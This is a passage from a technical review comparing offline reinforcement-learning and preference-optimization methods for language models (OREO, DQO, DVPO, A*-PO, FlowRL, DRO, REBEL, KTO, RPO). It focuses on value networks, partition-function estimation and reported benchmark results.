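OREO uses no weights but adds a direct KL penalty at each token. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own reproduction of DQO on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. OREO scored 77.3 on GSM8K and 52.5 on MATH, while DQO scored 75.1 and 49.4. This suggests that the KL penalty can stabilise training at least as well as the weights do. The evidence is weak because Ji and colleagues had not released their code, and a reproduction may miss important details.

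### Tokens, steps or whole responses

Wang and colleagues tested the size of the unit more directly by training token-level, step-level and response-level variants of OREO on GSM8K and MATH. They present the results only as a bar chart. The response-level variant did worse than the token-level one, which they attribute to poor credit assignment. The step-level variant did about as well as the token-level one and was slightly ahead on GSM8K. They suggest this may be because the value network is not accurate enough at each token, which adds noise to the token-level updates. They kept the token-level version as the default because it doesn't require splitting solutions into steps.

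The comparison may be unfair to the response-level variant. The token-level loss averages T squared residuals, one for each token, so each token's log-probability has a weight of 1/T. The response-level loss has a single squared residual that depends on every token, without the 1/T factor. Its gradient is therefore about T times larger relative to the KL penalty, which both variants average over tokens. The token-level variant uses a penalty coefficient α of 0.01. For a 300-token solution, the response-level variant would need an α of about 3 to keep the same balance. Wang and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 and chose 0.3, the largest. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

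This, together with DQO's poor results without weights, makes the case for token-level training weaker than either paper suggests. Finer credit assignment probably helps, but only if something else keeps training stable.

**Rewards for partial progress.** A token-level method can use rewards given partway through a response, whereas a whole-response method would add them up. Ji and colleagues created such rewards for Gemma. They split each failed solution into n segments and generated 20 completions from successive points in it. If at least one completion reached the right answer, they treated the reasoning up to that point as correct and gave each of its segments a reward of 1/n.

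With these rewards, greedy accuracy rose from 64.51 to 65.04 on GSM8K and from 24.90 to 25.22 on MATH, while sampled accuracy on MATH fell from 24.84 to 24.70. These differences are too small to separate from chance. The method also requires many new completions, which removes part of the appeal of offline training. And it changes the objective, since a failed solution with a late mistake now receives a higher reward than one with an early mistake.

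### What the value network learns

The soft Bellman equation gives a second estimate of a partial response's value, equal to the value of the prompt plus τ times the sum of the log-ratios of the tokens so far. Wang and colleagues call this the implicit value, in contrast to the explicit value from the separate network.

They compared the two estimates on alternative next steps for a partly solved problem. In the GSM8K example described earlier, a wrong addition lowered the explicit value from 0.816 to 0.385 and the implicit value by much less, but both were still higher for the correct step. On a harder MATH problem, only the explicit value was higher for the correct step. The MATH result is stronger evidence for the explicit value, because an undertrained policy could shrink the differences in implicit value without changing which step scores higher, but it is only one example.

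The explicit value is not close to V* either. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a small τ, V* is approximately 1 + τ log p, where p is the probability that the reference policy finishes with a correct answer. At τ = 0.03, a V* of 0.385 would mean the model recovers from the wrong addition about once in a billion attempts. If it recovered once in a hundred attempts, V* would still be 0.86. So the value network's output is probably much closer to the ordinary success rate among the recorded responses, which is also its regression target at the start of training, when the log-ratios are zero.

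Two more examples from DQO's value network fit this interpretation. On a MATH problem, the value was 0.25 and then 0.16 while the reasoning was correct, and fell to 0.01 at the first mistake. On a correct GSM8K solution, it rose unevenly from 0.59 to 1.06. The maximum reward is 1, so the final value is at least 0.06 too high.

A success rate may be more useful than V* for choosing between partial solutions. At τ = 0.03, V* is 0.98 for a partial solution with a 50% chance of success and 0.93 for one with a 10% chance, so small errors in the network's estimates could reverse their order.

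### Searching with the value network

Wang and colleagues tested whether OREO's value network can improve answers after training. The beam search described earlier, keeping B = 7 partial solutions at each step, raised accuracy over greedy decoding by 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a set of 500 MATH problems. These are relative improvements, so an 11.4% gain would raise a GSM8K score of 77.3 to about 86.

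They also used the value network to choose between sampled actions in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The success rate rose quickly as they sampled more actions, then levelled off at about five actions.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the explicit value distinguishes correct from incorrect steps better than the policy does. The search results support only the weaker claim that the value network contains useful information, because beam search with B = 7 considers up to 49 candidates at each step, whereas greedy decoding follows a single path. To show that the explicit value is better, they would need to rank the same candidates by the policy's log-ratios. Beam search also requires the developer to keep the value network after training and generate more candidates for every problem.

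### Pretraining the value function and freezing it

If the value stays close to the average reward in the data, learning it alongside the policy may be unnecessary. In the earlier two-response example, fixing V at the mean reward lowered the probability of response A by less than two percentage points.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, take this approach with Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO). The conference ICLR lists *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* in its 2026 programme. The method is an alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO usually starts with a trained reward model and then trains a value network, called the critic, together with the policy. DVPO replaces both the reward model and the critic with one value model:

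1. Train the value model on scored responses to predict the final reward from each partial response. The model also receives sample questions and answers from a policy, to indicate how that policy behaves.
2. Freeze the value model. Let the policy write new responses, and use the predicted value of each token to update it with PPO's clipped objective, which limits the size of each update.

DVPO is not an offline method, because step 2 generates new text, and it doesn't fit the optimality condition. DVPO therefore tests a frozen value function, but not the use of one in DRO.

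Huang and colleagues argue that a critic trained from a fixed reward model adds no information beyond the original dataset, so learning the value directly from that dataset is equivalent. They are right about the information, but the value of a partial response depends on which policy will complete it, and the policy changes during training. Their equivalence proof assumes that the fixed model stays close to the current policy's true values, which is the point in question.

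They trained the value model on UltraFeedback scores, or on scores from an existing reward model when they started from instruction-tuned models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with a language model as judge, the scores were:

| Starting model | Before training | PPO | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.4 | 13.5 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.3 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 12.6 | 19.4 | 24.7 |
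| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.6 | 36.3 | 39.2 |

DVPO also scored higher than PPO on two other benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, for all four models. The margins are negligible for the Llama 3 8B base model and larger for the instruction-tuned models. Huang and colleagues report that DVPO used 30–40% less GPU memory and 30–45% less training time, mainly because it trains one network during the policy stage instead of two.

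Huang and colleagues also compared the frozen value model with PPO's critic at the end of training. On held-out UltraFeedback responses, the frozen model's accuracy was 68.1% with Llama 3 8B and 64.5% with Mistral 7B, against 60.6% and 57.6% for the critic. On prompts from a different dataset, the frozen model also led, by 5.8 and 7.0 points. But the test favours the frozen model, which was trained on responses from many models. The critic is trained to predict rewards for the current policy's own responses, and they acknowledge that it predicts best on those.

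DVPO trains its value model on one-step targets, the most extreme form of bootstrapping, which seems to contradict the DQO result. Timing may explain the difference. DVPO finishes training the value model before the policy uses it, so early errors have time to disappear, whereas in DQO they affect the policy from the first update.

The DVPO experiments are good evidence that a frozen value model can work when the policy generates its own responses, but DVPO differs from PPO in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Huang and colleagues warn that a fixed value model may fail if the policy changes a lot. The risk is greater in an offline loss, where an error in V changes the direction of the average update. A value model pretrained on average rewards would usually be below V* when the data come from the reference policy, so freezing it in DRO would pull the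 policy towards imitating the data.

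## How well can the partition function be estimated from samples?

V* depends only on the reference policy's responses and their rewards, so a developer who can generate new text can estimate it without training a value network, by sampling a few of the policy's responses to each prompt and scoring them. This works well on prompts that the reference policy often answers correctly, but on hard prompts a few samples almost always give an estimate far from the true value.

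### The direct estimator

Draw n responses y₁, …, yₙ from the reference policy and put their average in place of the exact one:

V̂(x) = τ log[(1/n) · Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/τ)]

The expected value of the quantity in square brackets is Z for any n, but taking the logarithm makes V̂ too low on average. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. With n = 1, V̂ is the reward of the one response, so its average is the mean reward. As n grows, the average of V̂ rises towards V*.

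The bias can be severe when τ is small, because the exponential then gives a few high rewards almost all the weight. Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1. A failure contributes e⁰ = 1 to the average and a success contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,026. Z is 221.3, of which the successes supply 99.6%, and V* = 0.1 · log 221.3 = 0.540. With eight samples, the possible estimates are:

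| Successes among eight | Chance | V̂ | Mean reward of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.792 | 0.125 |
| 2 or more | 0.3% | 0.861 or more | 0.25 or more |

None of these estimates is close to 0.540. Their average is 0.061, and the true mean reward is 0.01. The average estimate rises to 0.364 with a hundred samples and to 0.534 with a thousand. The developer needs 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. When τ is small and the sample contains many successes, the bias is roughly τ(1 − p)/(2np), where p is the success rate and n is the number of samples, so n has to be well above 1/p.

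Errors in the estimated partition function Ẑ distort the policy. If every residual were zero with V̂ in place of V*, the policy's probabilities would add up to Z/Ẑ, which is 221 when all eight samples fail and 0.08 when one succeeds. Probabilities must add up to one, so the policy can't make every residual zero. With fixed data, it instead imitates the recorded responses when V̂ is too low and moves away from them when V̂ is too high, as described earlier.

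### Replacing the estimate with the mean reward

The simplest remedy is to use the mean reward in place of τ log Z. The mean is a biased estimate of V*, but it is much less noisy than V̂. In the example, the mean of eight rewards has a standard deviation of 0.035, compared with 0.212 for V̂.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, study this approximation in the training recipe for Moonshot AI's Kimi K1.5 and K2 models. The recipe is a form of policy mirror descent, which solves a series of KL-regularised problems, each with the latest policy as its reference. In round t, the current policy π_t writes a group of responses to each prompt, and training then minimises the average of

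(log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − [r(x,y) − r̄(x)]/τ)²

where r̄(x) is the mean reward. Apart from a constant factor, this is the DRO loss with V fixed at r̄ and π_t as both the reference policy and the behaviour policy.

**The implicit regulariser.** Xu and colleagues find the exact minimiser of this loss with unlimited samples. Write ρ(y) for the ratio π(y)/π_t(y). Minimising the loss subject to the probabilities summing to one gives, for every response,

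r(y) − r̄ − τ log ρ(y) = c · ρ(y)

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up. The earlier analysis of a wrong value gave the same equation, with c equal to the fitted value minus the fixed one. Solving for the ratio gives their Theorem 3.1:

ρ(y) = exp(Δ/τ − W[(c/τ) · exp(Δ/τ)])

Here Δ is r(y) − r̄, and W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of w · eʷ. The exact KL solution subtracts the same number from Δ/τ for every response. W subtracts more from responses with high rewards, so the update raises their probability less.

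The extra term c · ρ(y) is also what a second penalty would add. Xu and colleagues prove that the minimiser maximises

(average reward under π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_t) − (c/2) · χ²(π ‖ π_t)

where the χ² divergence is the average of (ρ − 1)² over responses from π_t. It penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. For rewards of 0 and 1, c approaches p(1 − p) as τ goes to zero, so this second penalty remains even when the KL penalty has almost vanished.

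In the 1% example, solving the equation numerically gives a success rate of 26% after one round, whereas the exact KL solution would give 99.6%. A second round, with the new policy as its reference, would reach about 95%, so a method that repeats the update can recover from the approximation. DRO never changes its reference policy, so its policy would stay at 26%.

**Why caution can help.** With few samples, the exact solution isn't available anyway. Xu and colleagues compare the mean-reward method with one that uses the direct estimator in the same loss. For each response, both methods calculate the baseline from the other responses in the group. If one of eight samples succeeds in the 1% example, the target log-ratios are:

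| Baseline | Success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 10 | −8.05 |
| Mean reward | 10 | −1.43 |
| True V* | 4.60 | −5.40 |

Both estimates imply far too large an increase in the probability of the success. The direct estimate also implies a 3,000-fold cut in the probability of each failure, while the mean reward implies only a fourfold cut. These results are consistent with Xu and colleagues' error bounds, under which the direct estimate needs at least about 1/p samples to become reliable.

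They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 responses per prompt and 16 updates on each batch. Scores are percentages on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The mean-reward method scored between 17.6 and 19.6 for three values of τ. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that takes its baseline from a group of sampled responses, scored 13.8. An ordinary policy gradient with fresh responses for every update scored 18.5, but took about 4.5 times as long per token. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the mean-reward method scored 44.0 and GRPO scored 32.2.

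Training with the direct estimate was highly unstable and could collapse, even at a much larger τ. This is good evidence against using the direct estimate with 16 samples and a small τ. The mean-reward method scored 19.6, 17.6 and 19.6 at τ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which looks more like noise than a trend.

### Estimating V* before training

The value V* belongs to a fixed reference policy, so it doesn't change while the policy trains. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, use this fact in a method called A*-PO, which has two stages:

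1. Before training, sample eight responses to every training prompt from the reference policy and calculate V̂. This requires no gradients, so fast text-generation software can do it in parallel.
2. During training, draw one response per prompt from the current policy and reduce the squared residual, with V̂ in place of V.

Brantley and colleagues assume that the reference policy has a success rate of at least v on every prompt. When τ is small, the part of their error bound that comes from estimating V* depends on N · v², where N is the number of samples per prompt. If v falls by a factor of ten, keeping the same guarantee takes a hundred times as many samples. They consider the assumption reasonable because they don't expect training to solve problems that the reference policy practically never solves.

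In practice, the two stages use different regularisation strengths, 0.5 for calculating V̂ in stage 1 and 0.001 for the training loss in stage 2. The larger strength makes the estimate smoother, but it also means that stage 1 doesn't estimate the optimal value for the problem that stage 2 solves. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, V* is 0.717 at strength 0.5 and 0.999 at strength 0.001. At a 1% success rate, it is 0.031 and 0.995 respectively.

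A*-PO can tolerate this mismatch because its training responses come from the current policy, so an error in V̂ mostly just adds noise.

The experiments show that A*-PO is efficient. Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and tested it on 500 held-out problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Training time in hours | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 74.4% | 20.5 | 0.133 |
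| GRPO | 73.2% | 20.2 | 0.172 |
| A*-PO | 76.2% | 11.0 | 0.078 |

The time for A*-PO includes stage 1. With the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, accuracy was about the same for all three methods, but A*-PO was still faster.

They also varied the quality of V̂ for the 3-billion-parameter model. Training reward rose almost steadily as the number of samples increased from 1 to 32, while test accuracy levelled off at about eight. Lowering the KL strength in stage 1 from infinity, where V̂ is the mean reward, towards 1/8 also helped. They suggest that lower values would make V̂ too optimistic. Errors in V̂ mainly add noise here, so these results show which baselines reduce noise. A method that trains on old data might need a different setting.

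The samples from stage 1 can also be used to filter prompts. If all eight responses to a prompt fail, V̂ is zero and the prompt is probably too hard. Dropping these prompts cut training time by 28% and slightly improved test accuracy.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) applies the same estimator to responses sampled from an older version of the policy. Its method, OAPL, copies the current policy, samples groups of responses from the copy, and trains on them with V̂ and the squared residual. The copy is also the reference policy, so the responses come from the distribution that the definition of Z requires. After a set number of training steps, OAPL makes a new copy and discards the old responses.

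Between copies, the training data no longer come from the current policy, so errors in V̂ can change the average update. Ritter and colleagues report that training still worked without importance weights when the copy was more than 400 gradient steps old. OAPL beat a version of GRPO with importance weights on three sets of competition mathematics problems. It also matched DeepCoder, a public coding model, on the LiveCodeBench programming benchmark with about a third as many generated responses. These results are the best evidence that the direct estimator can work with old data, although OAPL differs from GRPO in more than its baseline.

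The result seems to conflict with the collapse that Xu and colleagues observed, since both methods use the direct estimate in the same kind of loss. One difference is that OAPL includes each response in its own baseline. V̂ is then at least r − τ log n, so the target for any response is at most an n-fold increase in its probability. In the example with one success among eight responses, the target is to make the success 8 times as likely, not 22,026 times. The choice of τ could also matter, and neither paper tests which difference is responsible.

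### Learning log Z during training

FlowRL, from Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, trains a small network to predict log Z while the policy trains. Its loss comes from trajectory balance, a condition for the generative flow networks introduced earlier. These networks build an object step by step, and the condition requires that

Z · (probability of building the object along a path) = (score of the object) · (probability of retracing the path backwards)

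A language model writes from left to right, so there is only one path to each text and the probability of retracing it is 1. Zhu and colleagues set the score to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/τ). Taking logarithms and squaring the difference between the two sides gives

(log Z(x) + log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/τ)²

This is the Relative Trajectory Balance loss described earlier, which equals the DRO loss up to a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues then make three changes for long mathematical solutions:

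- They normalise the rewards in each group of eight responses to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- They multiply the loss by a clipped importance weight, because each group serves for several updates.
- They divide the log-probabilities by the length of the response to keep gradients from exploding.

Dividing by length also changes the solution. If every response has T tokens, setting the new residual to zero gives the optimal policy for a regularisation strength of τ/T. FlowRL uses τ = 1/15, so with 1,000-token responses the effective strength is 1/15,000. The policy that minimises the loss would then give nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring responses, although Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as a way to match the whole distribution of rewards instead of favouring the highest ones. Training stops long before reaching this minimum, which may be why the model's solutions remain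 diverse.

FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%. Removing the importance weights lowered FlowRL's average on the smaller model to 26.7%. As with DQO, the weights matter because the residuals are far from zero.

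In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the log Z predictions of FlowRL's network with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. They conclude that the network contributes almost nothing, because it starts from random weights and gets only a few hundred updates.

Their conclusion fits FlowRL, but it doesn't extend to DRO. FlowRL trains on fresh responses and corrects for small differences with importance weights, so log Z acts mainly as a baseline, and replacing it with random numbers leaves the average update almost unchanged. In an offline loss, random numbers would distort the average update. Richemond and colleagues also trained their value network for longer, 40,000 steps by default, whereas the FlowRL training log that Liu and colleagues analyse covers 421 steps.

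In that log, the size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 steps and averaged 3.2 × 10¹⁴, while GRPO's averaged 0.24. Liu and colleagues attribute this instability to the learned log Z. But they also say that they chose their random numbers, which are around 1, to match the distribution of log Z, and values that small could hardly produce gradients that large. The cause of the instability is therefore still unclear.

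Liu and colleagues' own method, GFlowRL, removes the network and uses the group average of

r(x,y)/τ − log[π_old(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where π_old is the policy that wrote the group. They describe this as a Monte Carlo estimate of log Z, but it estimates something lower. Multiplied by τ, it is the fitted value for π_old, which falls short of V* by τ · KL(π_old ‖ π*). At the start of training, when π_old equals the reference policy, it is simply the mean reward divided by τ. The gap closes as the policy approaches the optimum, which is an advantage over using the mean reward throughout.

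GFlowRL averaged 40.9% on the same six benchmarks, 5.3 points more than FlowRL. Most of this advantage depended on GFlowRL's limit on the size of the residuals, which FlowRL does not have. Without the limit, GFlowRL averaged 37.0%. The case for removing the network is stronger for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. FlowRL failed to converge on two such models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, while GFlowRL trained stably on both and slightly outperformed GRPO.

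### Using these methods on a fixed dataset

All of these methods generate new responses, and most of them need several responses per prompt:

| Method | New responses | Problem with one recorded response per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | A group per prompt in every round | The mean of one reward is that reward |
| A*-PO | Eight per prompt before training, then one per prompt at each step | All new responses need scores |
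| OAPL | A group per prompt for every new copy | V̂ from one response is its own reward |
| FlowRL | Eight per prompt in every batch | Normalising rewards requires a group |
| GFlowRL | A group per prompt in every batch | The group average equals the response's own target |

An unchanged policy learns nothing when the baseline is the response's own reward. FlowRL's problem is the easiest to fix. Removing the reward normalisation, the importance weights and the division by length turns its loss into the DRO loss, which needs only one response per prompt.

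Groups of recorded responses aren't enough to estimate Z if they come from an unknown behaviour policy μ. Their average exp(r/τ) estimates the partition function with μ, rather than π_ref, as the reference policy. Estimating Z requires weighting each term by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x), which the developer can't calculate without knowing μ.

Stage 1 of A*-PO is the most practical addition to an offline method. The developer samples responses from the reference policy once for the prompts in the dataset, scores them to estimate V̂, and then fits the policy to the recorded responses with V̂ held fixed. V̂ and the loss would then have to use the same regularisation strength, because errors in V̂ no longer average out. The developer would also need a way to score new text, which with thumbs-up data means training a reward model first.

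If the recorded responses come from the reference policy and the rewards are 0 or 1, a network could instead learn to predict the reference policy's success rate p from the prompt. The formula for Z then gives V* = τ log(1 − p + p · exp(1/τ)). Overestimating p by a factor of two raises this value by at most τ log 2, or 0.07 at τ = 0.1. In the 1% example, a prediction of 2% would give 0.609, much closer to the true 0.540 than any estimate from eight samples. None of these papers tests this approach, and it would depend on the network predicting very low success rates accurately.

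## Can the value function be left out?

The optimal value V*(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so a dataset with two responses to each prompt makes it unnecessary. Subtracting one response's optimality condition from the other's gives

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = τ · (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-ratios of the two responses. When each prompt has a single response, there is nothing to subtract. A method without a value network must then put something else in place of V*(x), or change the reward so that V*(x) has a simple formula.

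### Two responses to one prompt

If the equation holds for every pair of responses that the reference can produce, r − τℓ is the same number for all those responses. By the uniqueness argument for DRO, that number must be V*(x) and the policy must be π*. With full coverage, cancelling the value therefore does not change the solution.

Rafailov and colleagues used this cancellation in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), where the data show only which of two responses a person preferred. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Replacing the reward difference with log-ratios gives the loss

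−log σ(τ · (ℓ_w − ℓ_l))

This loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios widens, so if every label for a pair agrees, DPO has no finite target. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss instead, which Richemond and colleagues write as

(τ · (ℓ_w − ℓ_l) − 1)²

The target gap is now 1/τ, whether the preferred response is slightly better or far better.

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, keep the sizes of the rewards. Their loss is

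(r₁ − r₂ − τ · (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))²

which requires a score for each response. REBEL works in rounds. In each round, the current policy serves as the reference and writes one response of each pair, while the other can come from a fixed dataset. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained this way did better at summarisation than models trained with PPO or DPO. Because each round uses fresh responses, this says little about REBEL on purely offline data.

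REBEL is closely related to DRO. For a fixed policy, write g for r − τℓ. The DRO loss on one prompt is half the average of (g − V)² over the data, and the best V is the average of g. Substituting it leaves half the variance:

min over V of L = ½ · Var(g)

If y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the behaviour policy μ, the average of (g₁ − g₂)² is twice the variance, so

min over V of L = ¼ · (average of (g₁ − g₂)²)

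In the two-response example at the start of training, g is 1 for A and 0 for B. If the data contain both equally often, the variance is 0.25 and the loss is 0.125. Two independent draws differ half the time, so the average squared difference is 0.5, and a quarter of that is again 0.125.

Richemond and colleagues give this form in an appendix, with two errors. They write ½ instead of ¼, which only rescales the loss, and they draw both responses from the trained policy rather than from μ, which would make the method online. In another appendix, V has the wrong sign in the optimality condition, but it cancels in the next line, so the pairwise result is still correct.

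On recorded pairs, REBEL is DRO with a perfectly fitted value. This doesn't work with only one response per prompt, because the variance of a single number is zero whatever the policy. DRO-V avoids this problem by using a value network that also learns from other prompts.

A perfectly fitted value did not give REBEL an advantage over DPO in the offline experiments of *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025). They ran one round of REBEL with a fixed reference policy on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In four comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, REBEL matched DPO once and scored lower three times.

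Pairs also don't solve the problem of missing responses. In the earlier example, where the data contains A and B but not C, the pairwise condition fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's. Every policy in that example's table satisfies this condition, including the one that gives C a probability of 0.453.

### One value for the whole batch

Richemond and colleagues also describe DRO-P, a version of DRO for single responses that trains only the policy. It calculates the variance of r − τℓ across a batch of records from different prompts, as if they all belonged to one prompt. This is the DRO loss with the same value for every prompt in the batch.

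The total variance of g across a dataset is the average variance within prompts plus the variance between the prompts' averages. The average of g on a prompt is the fitted value V^π(x), so

½ · (total variance of g) = ½ · (average variance within prompts) + ½ · (variance of V^π(x) between prompts)

The first term on the right is the correct loss. The second penalises differences in the policy's fitted value between prompts. Training reduces this penalty by raising the log-probabilities of recorded responses on easy prompts, which lowers the fitted value there, and by lowering them on hard prompts. The penalty does no harm if V* is the same for all prompts, which is also true of using any constant value.

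For the earlier prompts, on which the reference succeeds 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, solving for the policy and a shared value together gives a shared value of about 0.647 when τ = 1 and the data come from the reference. This is higher than 0.571, the average of the three optimal values. On the hard prompt, the probability of the good response rises to 0.449, compared with 0.232 under the optimal policy. The KL penalty is so large that the policy scores 0.045 on the objective for that prompt, less than half the untrained reference's 0.1.

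DRO-P's pseudocode has errors of its own. Differentiating the variance loss and dividing by τ gives the update direction

(average of (r − r̄) · ∇ log π) − (τ/2) · ∇ Var(ℓ)

where r̄ is the batch's mean reward. Algorithm 2 of the paper uses r instead of r − r̄ and τ instead of τ/2. The missing r̄ matters most with thumbs-up data. The variance penalises differences between log-ratios but not their average, so an uncentred reward of 0 or 1 keeps pushing up the recorded responses as a group. In the paper's experiments the rewards have mean 0 across the dataset, which makes this error nearly harmless.

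Richemond and colleagues report, without figures, that DRO-P beat the starting model but did worse than DRO-V. The nearest published evidence is the ablation described earlier, in which DRO-V lost 4.5 points when it used a single learned value per batch.

**KTO.** Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, also learns from single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable. Its name comes from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, and the loss for one record is

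λ_D · [1 − σ(τ · (ℓ − z₀))] for a desirable response

λ_U · [1 − σ(τ · (z₀ − ℓ))] for an undesirable one

The constants λ_D and λ_U weight the two kinds of response. Here τ controls how quickly the loss flattens out, and in practice changing it has a similar effect to changing the strength of a KL penalty.

If z₀ were specific to each prompt, it would cancel the value much as a second response does. At π*, τℓ equals r − V* and τz₀ equals the policy's mean reward minus V*, so subtracting them cancels V* and leaves the reward minus the mean reward. But KTO shares one reference point across prompts. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes it as an average over all prompts in the dataset, and Richemond and colleagues describe the same simplification as assuming a constant partition function within a batch.

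An error in the shared value does less harm in KTO than in DRO-P. In DRO, an error in V can change whether a response's probability goes up or down. In KTO, the label determines the direction and z₀ affects only the size of the step, which is largest when ℓ is near z₀ and shrinks towards zero as ℓ moves away from it.

The disadvantage is that KTO doesn't account for how hard a prompt is. At the start of training, a thumbs up gets the same push on a prompt with a 10% success rate as on one with a 90% success rate. With the correct values at τ = 1, the reward minus the value is 0.841 on the hard prompt and 0.065 on the easy one, a 13-fold difference. The KTO loss also doesn't lead to the KL-regularised optimum. In the two-response example, if A always gets a thumbs up and B always gets a thumbs down, the loss pushes A's probability towards 1, but the optimum is 0.731.

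In practice, these simplifications may do little harm to performance. Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate labelled responses and found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Their data already had labels, but numerical scores need a cut-off to turn them into labels. When Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO, they used the batch's mean reward as the cut-off, so a poor answer to an easy prompt could count as desirable.

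### Calculating the value from recorded responses

When a dataset has several responses to the same prompt, it is tempting to calculate the partition function from them. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* does this in a method called Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO). For a prompt with recorded responses y₁ to y_k, it sets

V̂(x) = τ log Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) · exp(r_j/τ)

and trains the policy to bring each log-ratio to (r − V̂)/τ.

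The formula looks like the definition of V*, but the sum includes only the recorded responses. These usually have a minute total probability under the reference, so V̂ is far too low. With one recorded response, V̂ is r + τ log π_ref(y|x), and the target log-ratio is

(r − V̂)/τ = −log π_ref(y|x)

The reward cancels, leaving a target log-ratio of −log π_ref(y|x). This means log π(y|x) = 0, so the policy is trained to produce the recorded response with probability 1, whether it got a thumbs up or a thumbs down.

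With several recorded responses, the target probabilities sum to one over those responses, so all other text gets zero probability. In the three-response example, RPO's formula gives V̂ = 0.397, the value in the row of the earlier table where C has zero probability. These targets would be optimal only if every unrecorded response had a reward of negative infinity.

The error is much larger for real text. Suppose a prompt has two recorded responses with reference log-probabilities of −150 and −200 and rewards of −1 and 1, and τ = 1. V̂ is about −151, so the target log-ratios are 150 for the worse response and 152 for the better one. The difference of 2 is correct, but a value near zero would have lowered the probability of the worse response and raised that of the better one. RPO raises both enormously, so its first updates almost entirely imitate the dataset. If the responses came from the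 reference, replacing the π_ref-weighted sum with a plain average would fix this, but that is the direct estimator, which has the problems described earlier.

**The experiments.** The RPO paper trains Flan-T5 models with 77 million, 783 million and 2.85 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, with τ = 1. Two language models, Mistral and LLaMA, judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that RPO won:

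| Judge and model size | Against the starting model | Against KTO | Against DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, small | 82.8 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
| Mistral, large | 84.2 | 86.5 | 84.9 |
| Mistral, XL | 83.0 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| LLaMA, small | 63.7 | 65.8 | 65.3 |
| LLaMA, large | 73.0 | 72.3 | 74.8 |
| LLaMA, XL | 68.4 | 61.2 | 67.2 |

RPO did well, but the DRO baseline apparently didn't learn much. RPO beat DRO about as often as it beat the starting model, and slightly more often in five of the six rows. By contrast, in Richemond and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, DRO-V beat its starting model in about four out of five comparisons.

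RPO's good results, like DRO-V's, could also come from imitation. UltraFeedback's responses are probably better than a small T5 model's own, so copying them would help. RPO also led on most of the automatic metrics, several of which measure overlap with high-scoring responses from the dataset. Win rates over the starting model changed by at most three points between regularisation strengths of τ = 1 and τ = 5. The paper interprets this as robustness, but we would also expect it if the reward had little influence. A comparison with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same responses would have tested this, but the paper doesn't include one.

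**Is joint training unstable?** DRO's policy and value networks depend on each other, and an error in V biases the policy update. The case for RPO is that this makes training unstable, but the RPO paper shows no training curves or diverging runs for DRO. Its weak DRO baseline could be due to instability, a coding error or poorly chosen settings. Matrenok and colleagues also say that joint training gives up stability, but they did not test DRO, partly because it has no public implementation.

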